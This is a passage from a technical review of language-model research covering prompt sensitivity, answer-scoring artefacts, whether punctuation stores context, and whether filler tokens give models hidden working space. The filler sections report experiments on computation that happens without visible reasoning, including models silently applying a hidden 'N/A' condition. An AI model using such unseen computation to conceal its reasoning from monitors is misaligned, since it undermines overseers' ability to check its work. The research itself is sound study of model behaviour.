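The two large models were much more stable, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 percentage points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness, but the models also differ in their training. Both large models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. The figures are also hard to compare with the 76 points that Sclar and colleagues report, because that is their most extreme case and the figures in this table are averages. The spread also tends to grow as more formats are tested, since each one can set a new best or worst score.

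Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on the eight open models. The table shows the number of models on which each remedy lowered the spread by a statistically significant amount.

| Remedy | How it works | Models with lower spread | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects the score of each option by its average over many questions | 6 of 8 | Does badly when one option is correct far more often than the others |
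| Template ensembles | Average the probabilities from several formats | 4 of 8 | Reduce accuracy and need one run per format |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added weights on the same content in different formats | 1 of 8, with a higher spread on another | Reduced accuracy when the training data came from other tasks |

For a batch of B questions x_1, …, x_B, batch calibration gives answer y to question x the score

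score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σ_b log p(y | x_b)

Suppose a format raises the log-probability of "A" by 1 on every question. The average for "A" also rises by 1, so subtracting the average removes the shift. Batch calibration's success on six models suggests that formats often make a model favor particular answers without affecting its ability to tell the questions apart. But if "A" is the correct answer to 90% of the questions, its average should be high, and subtracting it makes the predictions worse. When the researchers made one answer that common, batch calibration's performance dropped more than any other method's.

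Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy considerably, so its small effect on the spread is surprising. Adding a penalty for predictions that differed between formats lowered accuracy and increased the spread compared with fine-tuning alone. Another remedy, *sensitivity-aware decoding*, penalises answers whose probabilities vary when random tokens in the prompt change. It ranked last on a measure of how well predictions agreed with the correct answers.

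### A bound on the change in log-probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning get different predictions. Let h_0 be the hidden state at some layer for the original prompt and h_1 the hidden state for the edited one. If the two are close, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, gives the approximate change in the log-probability of the correct answer y:

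log p(y | h_1) − log p(y | h_0) ≈ g · (h_1 − h_0)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as each number in h_0 changes. A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so under this approximation

|log p(y | h_1) − log p(y | h_0)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖h_1 − h_0‖

For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 3.5 nats, so the edit could make the correct answer up to 33 times more or less likely.

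Liu and Chu calculated these quantities for eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. The researchers contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier that brings pictures of the same class closer together over much of its depth. They argue that language models instead push equivalent prompts apart, which leaves room for different predictions.

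Two further results support a link between the distance and prompt sensitivity. Within each model family, models with a higher bound also scored higher on an existing measure of sensitivity, although no family had more than three models. When the researchers forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edits by how far each moved the model's hidden states. In Qwen1.5-4B, on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved them furthest, followed by small changes to spaces, capitals and punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms had the least effect. They attribute this to tokenization, since a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. To a human reader, by contrast, an extra space is usually a smaller change than a different word.

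A high bound allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs, because the bound ignores the direction in which the hidden state moves. The first-order change is the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between g and h_1 − h_0. Hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/55. If the edit in the example moved the hidden state in a random direction, the first-order change would typically be about 0.06 nats, compared with the bound of 3.5 nats.

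The growing distance is also hard to interpret, because each layer adds to the residual stream and its vectors tend to get longer. If two vectors double in length and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them doubles too. Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done the same for the language model, where the distance was 70. Li, Deng and Nie compared angles instead, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The hidden states of original and edited code were almost unrelated in the first layer, much more similar in the middle layers for most rules, and less similar again in the last layer. Their result comes from a different model and different edits, but it casts doubt on the claim that language models only push equivalent inputs apart.

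A Taylor expansion is accurate only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too long. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation can introduce errors. Because the inequality omits the higher-order terms, it is not a guaranteed limit. The inequality also treats the prompt as a single vector, although before the last layer the prediction also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions.

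### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Many benchmarks use fixed rules to extract an answer from the model's response. A rule that extracts a single letter after "Answer:" could miss a correct response such as "It must be the second option". If one prompt format leads to more such responses than another, measured accuracy changes even though the model chooses the same option.

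The study compared such rules with a *language-model judge*, a second model that grades responses as correct or incorrect. With the judge, accuracy was higher on average and varied much less between prompts, which suggests that the rules had rejected valid answers. Carefully designed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's. On newer benchmarks scored by a judge, the results from 12 prompt templates had a rank correlation of 0.81, so rankings were mostly similar across templates.

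Results from Seleznyov and colleagues support part of this objection. They scored the same models in two ways. The first required the model's generated answer to match the correct one exactly after some clean-up. The second took the most probable of the listed options as the model's answer, so extraction errors could not affect the score. The table shows accuracy on the 52 tasks, plus or minus twice the standard deviation across formats.

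| Model | Generated answer | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 ± 0.32 | 0.66 ± 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 ± 0.28 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.46 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.09 |

The second method removed about nine-tenths of the variation for Gemma 2 9B but left most of it for Llama 3.2 1B. Exact matching can therefore produce most of the measured sensitivity in one model and little in another. The variation that remains comes from the probabilities themselves, so better answer extraction can't remove it.

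Some of the variation in generated answers is real rather than an artefact. If a model writes a paragraph when it should reply with a letter, a human reader may still find the right answer, but software that needs the letter will fail.

Experiments on program code avoid the problem of matching words because they score a program by whether it passes its tests. Changes to spaces and naming styles still altered 8 to 9% of the outcomes. The objection about word matching is stronger against large swings in average accuracy than against changes in individual answers. Even if a judge finds 70% of the answers correct under every format, individual answers may still change between right and wrong in equal numbers.

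### Edits that are neutral on average

Researchers can use this balance to check whether an edit is neutral, since accuracy should rise if the edit gives away the answer and fall if it misleads the model. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) applied such a check to 26 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They put a sentence on the same general topic, written by GPT-4.1, before the question. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before a problem about visitor numbers at Buckingham Palace. The added sentence moves the whole question to a later position but doesn't change its distance from the answer slot.

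On a set of high-school statistics questions, the researchers collected 30 responses to each original question and 30 to edited versions. For each question they calculated

Δ = correct responses after the edit − correct responses before it

In all 26 models, the values of Δ were centred near zero, so the added sentences did not systematically help or mislead the models on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not prove every sentence was neutral.

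The average change can be near zero even when accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others. Some differences will arise by chance. When a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 30 responses typically differ by about four correct answers even when the prompt is unchanged.

Wu and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of responses as well. Their measure, *cross-contextual consistency*, is 1 minus a scaled distance between the responses to the original question and those to its edited versions. A value of 1 means the two sets have the same distribution. Unlike the rates for program code, it does not count flipped answers. On the statistics questions, newer models tended to be more consistent. The researchers also examined questions from six benchmarks and called some of them brittle because models usually answered them correctly but with low consistency.

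Consistent answers were more likely to be correct. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 91.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring answers by agreement among repeated responses to the unedited question gave 86.1%, so the added sentences provided information that repetition alone did not. On the statistics questions, the figures were 59.7% and 57.7% respectively. Wrong answers to many of those questions stayed the same after the edit, which Wu and colleagues attribute to misconceptions that the models share.

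## Whether punctuation and function words store context

Razzhigaev and colleagues argue that models store context at punctuation marks and at function words such as "the", which seem to carry little information. If so, in "John hates parties. One day he went to a gala", the vector at the full stop may encode by a middle layer that John hates parties, and later tokens may get that fact from the full stop instead of from "hates".

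### How a summary differs from an attention sink

Suppose an attention head at "gala" gives the full stop a weight of 0.6. Suppose one number in the full stop's value vector is +1 after "John loves parties" and −1 after "John hates parties". The head then adds +0.6 or −0.6 at "gala", so "gala" receives information about John's attitude without attending to the verb.

Attention weights alone can't show that this is happening. A head may give the same weight to a full stop whose value is 0.1 in both sentences, which then adds 0.06 regardless of what John thinks of parties. Such a token is an *attention sink*, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little content. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token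 is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token of a text, the best-known sink, has unusually small value vectors.

Full stops can also be attention sinks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) connected sinks with *massive activations*, single numbers in a hidden state that are about a thousand or more times larger than the median. In LLaMA2-7B, these appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting the same four to their averages over 100 texts left it at 68.94%. The model depends on these numbers, but they are nearly the same in every text, so they can't carry information specific to one text.

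The rest of the full stop's hidden state could still hold content, since the researchers did not change it. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that the normalisation before attention turns states with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. A state in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 numbers, with a median size of about 0.2. If two of them are 2,600 and 1,500, normalisation divides every number by about 47, and a typical one shrinks to 0.004. In a state where all the numbers are about 0.2, it would become about 1. A full stop with massive activations is therefore poorly suited to storing a summary.

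Whether a full stop is an attention sink depends on the model and on where the full stop stands. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop is one. According to Sun and colleagues, GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token, while Mistral-7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

### Deleting punctuation and function words

To score how much context each token holds, Razzhigaev and colleagues combined its hidden states from all layers into one vector e_i, using a small trained network. They then trained a copy of the model to write out the preceding text from that vector. The score for token i is

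C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_(i−1) | e_i)

where w_1 to w_(i−1) are the tokens before it. A lower score means that the vector contains more of the context. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in the OPT, Phi and Llama models, while nouns had some of the highest.

A low score may mean that a token's state holds context for predicting the very next token, rather than storing it for later ones. Thousands of nouns could follow "the", so the model needs context to predict which one comes next, whereas grammar alone often narrows the options after a noun.

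To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers deleted them from the prompts of four models. They either deleted whole classes of tokens by rule or told GPT-4o to delete stop words (common function words) and punctuation where this would not change the meaning. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong-4k, which scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. The table shows the original accuracy and the change in percentage points.

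| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | −0.7 | −1.2 | −5.1 | −2.1 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 42.3% | −1.2 | −1.0 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | −1.1 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −0.6 | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0% | −4.3 | −3.4 | −8.6 | −3.3 |
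| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 37.3% | −5.1 | −0.5 | −4.9 | −6.1 |
| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | −2.9 | +0.1 | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| BABILong, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.6% | −3.3 | −1.8 | −4.0 | −5.8 |

Deleting punctuation did more damage in the long texts, as expected if punctuation stores context. But it also removed many more tokens from those texts and made a much longer stretch of text look strange, which could explain the difference.

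On BABILong, GPT-4o's selective deletions did slightly more harm than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark, both to Mistral (31.2% accuracy against 31.4%) and to Qwen (30.8% against 32.2%). These differences may be chance, but selective deletions should do less harm, so the results don't suggest that GPT-4o found a harmless set of tokens. Its instructions also allowed some loss of meaning. If deleting everything would change the meaning, GPT-4o was supposed to delete the words that contributed least.

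Deletion also brings the remaining words closer together, which can change predictions because all four models use rotary embeddings. It can produce unusual text, such as "John hates parties One day he went gala". The deletion experiments can't separate either effect from the loss of a stored summary.

### Blocking attention while keeping the text

A researcher can avoid these problems by leaving the text intact and blocking later tokens from attending to certain earlier ones. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with prompts that contained an instruction, four labelled examples and a test question. The researchers divided the examples' tokens into content words, stop words (including punctuation) and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:". They let the model process the examples normally, then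 blocked the test question from attending to one type of token, but always left the labels visible. The table shows average accuracy on six classification tasks and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Content words blocked | Stop words blocked | Template blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
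| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

Content words far outnumber the other types, yet blocking attention to them hardly mattered. Deleting them from the prompt did more harm, leaving Llama 33B at 70.4%, compared with 80.1% when the researchers only blocked attention. Before the block took effect, the other tokens could already have received information from the content words, which deletion removes entirely. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model collects this information at template tokens and stop words. Some of the 9.7-point gap may instead arise because examples without content words look odd.

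The large losses in the last column are weaker evidence of storage than they look. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a four-category news task fell to 0.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering with one of the labels. Template tokens show the model what kind of answer to give, and blocking them removes that cue. The small losses for stop words are also ambiguous, because a summary stored at a comma may duplicate information still available from the content words.

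Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM*, added a comparison with an equal amount of other text. Without retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they restricted its attention to the first three tokens, the 256 nearest tokens and all *separators*, meaning punctuation marks and whitespace such as line breaks. On school mathematics problems with eight worked examples, it scored 77.2%, compared with 77.8% under full attention, while using 47% of the KV cache. When they dropped the distant separators and kept the 380 nearest tokens instead, using about as much of the cache, accuracy was 70.9%. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals also worked significantly worse than keeping separators.

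Separators are therefore more useful than an equal number of other tokens. But most school mathematics questions fit within 256 tokens, so the separators may have helped mainly with the distant worked examples. Chen and colleagues also hid a single fact in a long text. The model with separators usually found it, while the version without them could not.

### Setting hidden states to zero

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient for correct answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". A prompt might read "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" To test necessity, they set the states of full stops and question marks to zero after one layer,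 then ran the later layers. To test sufficiency, they set all the other states to zero instead.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In layers 7 to 11, counting from zero, accuracy stayed high when only full stops and question marks kept their states. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of them.

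The clear result in GPT-2's later layers depends mostly on the question mark, which was sufficient there without the full stops. In the example above, the question mark is also the last token. If the model computes its answer at that position, zeroing the question mark removes the answer and keeping it preserves the answer, so neither result would show that punctuation earlier in the text stores context. If DeepSeek and Gemma also computed their answers there, zeroing the question mark in their last layers should ruin the answers, but it did not. The three models may therefore differ in where they compute the answer.

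Better evidence comes from layer 7 of GPT-2, where accuracy stayed high when only the full stops kept their states. The later layers must have recovered the information from those states.

Zeroing also creates an input that the model never meets in ordinary use. Suppose a head gives ten tokens a score of −2 each, so each has a weight of 0.1. In a model that adds no constants when it computes keys, a zeroed state has a key of zero and a score of 0. If one of the ten tokens is a zeroed full stop, its weight becomes

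1 / (1 + 9e⁻²) = 0.45

and the other nine fall to 0.06 each. The full stop now contributes nothing and also draws attention away from the words. Zeroing a sink can have the opposite effect, because it releases attention that the sink had absorbed.

One GPT-2 result suggests that such side effects matter. In layer 4, accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its state. It fell gradually as the researchers restored more of the other words while keeping the full stops at zero, even though the model then had more of the original text. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other words dilute the question mark's effect.

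### Swapping one summary for another

Replacing the state at a full stop with the state from a full stop in another sentence avoids the artificial zeros. If the full stop is only a sink, the two states are nearly the same and the swap should change little. Chauhan and colleagues gave the full stop after "Dave is nice" the state of the one after "Ben is purple" and asked whether Ben is purple. DeepSeek's answers matched "Ben is purple" about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap hardly changed Gemma's answers.

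Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran a more tightly controlled test of this kind in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people who love or hate parties. Each story put one of them at a gala and ended with a prompt such as "John feels very", and the researchers compared the logits of "excited" and "nervous". They then replaced value vectors with those from a story of equal length in which the feelings were reversed, keeping the attention weights fixed so the model couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere.

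| Value vectors replaced | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases about parties, including the commas | −75% |
| The same phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

The commas had about as much effect as all the words before them. In a related test, the researchers inserted irrelevant text after each statement about parties. With no inserted text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 inserted tokens and 1.15 with 22. Inserting irrelevant text may make a model rely more on punctuation.

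The effect also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then replaced each comma's state with the average comma state. This average keeps whatever all commas have in common, including any constant the model depends on, and removes what is specific to the review. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Removing only the direction that represents sentiment lowered accuracy by 18 points when done at the commas and by 38 points when done at every token. Removing random directions from every token changed accuracy by less than 1%.

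Sentiment is easy to summarise in a single number, so these results may not apply to more complicated facts. Content words can also store context. GPT-2 small stored its summary of a short film review's sentiment at the word "movie".

### Which controls the studies ran

Each control in the table removes at least one explanation that competes with storage.

| Control | What it rules out | Who ran it |
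|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the token but keep the text | Changed distances and unusual text | Bai and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Keep an equal number of other tokens instead | Any extra tokens would help as much | Chen and colleagues |
| Replace the state with an average | The model needs only a constant | Sun and colleagues for massive activations; Tigges and colleagues for commas |
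| Swap in a state from another sentence | Damage from zeros, or a constant sink | Chauhan and colleagues; Tigges and colleagues |
| Keep attention weights fixed during a swap | A shift of attention to other tokens | Tigges and colleagues |
| Delete the token but keep all later position numbers | Changed distances | None of these studies |
| Compare deletion with an edit that makes the text equally unusual | Unfamiliar text | None of these studies |

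The deletion experiments need the last two controls. One could also check them by leaving the MMLU and BABILong prompts intact and replacing the state at each punctuation mark with the average state for that mark. If deletion lowers accuracy because it removes summaries stored at the punctuation marks, this replacement should lower accuracy about as much. A much smaller drop would mean that most of the loss after deletion comes from altering the text.

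## Adding filler tokens before the answer

Experiments on punctuation can't easily separate a full stop's role in storing information from its role in marking the end of a sentence. A row of dots after "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" doesn't mark the end of a sentence, and it carries no information about silicon because the same dots follow every question. If adding the dots still raises accuracy, the model may be using the vectors at their positions as working space. But the dots may instead cue the model to answer in the right form, or to treat the question as a test, without any calculation about silicon at those positions.

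### More width but no more depth

For a question of 100 tokens, each causal attention head compares 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself. Adding 100 dots after the question raises this to 20,100. Each layer then makes about four times as many comparisons, but the number of layers stays the same.

Pfau and colleagues base the TC⁰ limit described earlier on Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a constant-depth circuit, with a number of gates polynomial in n, can simulate a transformer reading n tokens. Adding n² dots makes the number of gates polynomial in n + n², which is still polynomial in n, and the depth stays constant. Filler therefore can't take a transformer outside TC⁰. Researchers believe some problems lie outside it, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer with dots might still solve small cases of such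 a problem, but not cases of every size.

Filler may nevertheless help with problems inside TC⁰. The search for three inputs that sum to zero, described earlier for pairs of digits, asks whether

∃i ∃j ∃k : x_i + x_j + x_k = 0 (mod 10)

The formula has three nested quantifiers (∃ means "there is"), one for each input to choose. Twelve inputs contain 66 pairs and 220 triples. The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but a layer of attention only compares pairs. Pfau and colleagues point out that a problem with n inputs and k nested quantifiers becomes solvable with n^k filler tokens, because each token can check one combination. Each token's combination must be computable from its position encoding. The claim that transformers can't solve such problems without filler is a conjecture.

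### Early tests and later gains

The first tests on commercial models mostly found no benefit. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots, and Sachan ran a similar test. Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering immediately. GPT-4, which Lanham and colleagues did not test, improved strongly on some of Sachan's tasks and not at all on others. The models that gained nothing may have been unable to use filler, or the question-answering and mathematics benchmarks may have been unsuitable for detecting a benefit.

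To separate these possibilities, Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on the three-input search. The model reached 100% accuracy with filler but failed without it, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the number of inputs grew to 12.

The paper's second task required the model to count pairs that sum to zero, but the digits had been shifted by a set of offsets, and only the last input token identified which set. Under causal attention, earlier positions can't attend to that token, so they can't reverse the shift. Filler positions after it can, and the model with filler reached 94% accuracy. A long document followed by a question has the same structure, because the model processes the document before the question that determines which information is relevant.

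The models needed special training data to learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues mixed the filler examples with written solutions that listed the sum of every pair. A model can compute each of these sums at a single dot, without using the others. When the written solutions instead contained steps that depended on earlier results, as human reasoning usually does, the models did not learn to use filler. Ordinary text contains few solutions with independent steps, so this result gave little reason to expect gains in models without such training.

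In 2023, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a special pause token that delays the answer. According to Brauer and colleagues, models trained with the token from pretraining onward improved on several benchmarks, while adding it only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Greenblatt then found gains in newer commercial models that had no filler-specific training. Brauer and colleagues cite his result for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34% when a count to 300 came before the answer.

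Later attempts to train models to benefit from filler have mostly failed. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to multiply four-digit numbers after writing filler. Its accuracy rose, but the trained model scored 73.6% with a sequence of random numbers before the answer and 73.2% without one, a difference of less than one standard error over 10,000 trials. Fine-tuning the same model on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5 also improved its direct answers, but adding filler still didn't help.

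### Gains by task and model

Brauer and colleagues tested large open models on four tasks:

- **One fact:** add a number to a retrieved fact, as in the question about silicon.
- **Two facts:** add the atomic numbers of two elements.
- **Letter:** give a letter from a name that the model must first retrieve, such as the last letter of a state's capital.
- **Equations:** follow a chain of definitions among irrelevant ones, such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?" The steps are 102, 81, 243 and 164.

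Every prompt contained five worked examples with the same filler as the test question, and an instruction to give only the answer. For each case, the table shows accuracy without filler and with one of the better fillers.

| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
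| Two facts | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Letter | Qwen 3 480B | 43% | 47% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Filler tokens didn't improve Qwen 3 480B's addition, so the effect doesn't appear in every large model. Kimi K2.5 had learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, filler tokens helped it about as much as they had helped its predecessor.

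Filler can disturb a calculation as well as help it. The small gain for DeepSeek V3 on two facts was the net result of many changed answers. With a count as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, and the significance level that Brauer and colleagues report for this comparison (p ≈ 0.0005) implies that roughly 80 went from right to wrong.

Filler placed before the question gave no gain. The computation explanation predicts this, because those positions can't attend to the question. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar result in Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, the model scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with filler after the question and 73.4% with filler before it. On nested arithmetic, the figures were 45.8%, 52.5% and 44.2%.

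The other control shuffled the filler. On the one-fact task, dots, numbers in order and the alphabet all brought DeepSeek V3 to about 72%, but scrambling the numbers or the alphabet lowered the score by about 10 points. Scrambled filler was still better than none, so the order accounts for roughly half of the gain. The order shouldn't matter if the model needed only extra positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler's content is unimportant as long as the sequence doesn't disrupt the model.

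Accuracy rose as the filler got longer, then levelled off and eventually fell. For one fact, it stayed level from about 100 to 500 dots or numbers.

### Could the filler be only a cue?

One version of the cue objection is that the worked examples, which show a question, then filler, then a correct answer, may have taught the model to expect a correct answer after filler. Brauer and colleagues reply that the examples have the same structure in every condition, but the gain varies with the type, length and position of the filler.

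That reply rules out an effect of the example format alone, but the filler itself could still act as a cue. An ordered count to 50 could be a better cue than a scrambled one, and a cue might work only when it comes right before the answer. The position control can't exclude this, because filler placed before the question can't attend to the question and is also no longer next to the answer.

A written instruction about the filler doesn't seem to be necessary. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication with a sentence about filler in its instructions, and 80.8% when Baherwani and colleagues removed that sentence.

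The model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 do this before answering the equations. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts, and in most of the others it skipped the dots. When it followed the format, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25, which is close to the 46% it reached when the prompt already contained filler.

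Blocking attention tests the cue more directly. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples and put a count before the answer. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they stopped the count from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. With 1,000 problems, a gain of 3.6 points could be chance, but the log-probability measure also improved, by 0.63 without the block and 0.64 with it. In another run with a lower baseline, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with the count, and to 48.8% with the count and the block.

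Computation on the problem at the filler positions can't explain this gain. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or have some positional effect. The gain is also consistent with the filler acting as a cue, since the answer position can attend to the count even if the count can't attend to the question.

In another of their experiments, the filler seems to act as a cue, although they interpret the result differently. They told models to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a hidden condition, such as being odd. Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication accuracy did not fall. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8%, but its accuracy on the other products fell from 69.4% to 52.1%.

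The researchers count both results as hidden computation, and attribute Qwen's jump to a shortcut that lowers its accuracy on the main task. But a product is odd only if both factors are odd, so checking this takes only the last digit of each factor. A model that never writes "N/A" without filler, and almost always does with it, has probably begun to follow an instruction that it had not been following, which would explain the change without any extra room for arithmetic.

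### Exchanging the filler's stored keys and values

A cue that is the same for every question can't indicate which answer to give. If the filler positions contain information about a particular question, moving that information to another prompt should change that prompt's answer to match. Brauer and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V3 on 500 pairs of one-fact questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact.

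Suppose the target question asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the donor question asks for that of tungsten plus 62, which is 136. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and keep both KV caches.
2. In the target's cache, replace the entries at the filler positions with the donor's, in every layer, and leave the rest alone.
3. Let the model predict the answer from this mixed cache, which still contains the question about silicon.

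With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 (95% interval 8 to 13) in the model's predictions. It became the top prediction in 13% of the pairs, which the researchers call a full swap. The share was 22% among pairs where the model had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. Longer filler made the effect stronger.

Damage to the target's calculation can't easily explain this, because it should make wrong numbers more likely in general, not 136 in particular. Full swaps may be rare because the original question is still in the cache, where the answer slot can attend to it directly.

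The answer slot attends less to the question when filler is present. Without filler, its attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, 3–4% of its attention at that layer went to the question, while 13% went to the filler with 10 dots and 18% with 100. In every case, most of its attention went to the instructions and worked examples.

The results for the equations were similar. Across 409 pairs with the same final arithmetic but different values for the queried variable, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of the pairs, but only 6.4% were full swaps, in which the donor's answer replaced the target's.

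These transplants show that the filler positions contain information about the question and that the answer depends on it. They don't show whether that information is a finished calculation or a copy of the question. If the positions held only the name "tungsten", transplanting them could also make 136 more likely. However, lens readings of the same positions do show intermediate values, such as a retrieved atomic number.

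The transplants also don't measure how much of the gain in accuracy comes from this information. A model may use filler tokens for a calculation it could have done without them. Blocking attention from the filler tokens to the question in DeepSeek V3 would show how much of its 30-point gain on the equations depends on that attention. Baherwani and colleagues ran that kind of test only on Qwen3-235B, and Brauer and colleagues ran the transplants only on DeepSeek V3. Both results can be right, with filler acting as working space in one model and as something simpler in the other.

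### Seventeen fillers and thirteen models

Baherwani and colleagues compared thirteen models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt had ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change with filler, in percentage points, for the ten models for which the researchers could write the start of the response.

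| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
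| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
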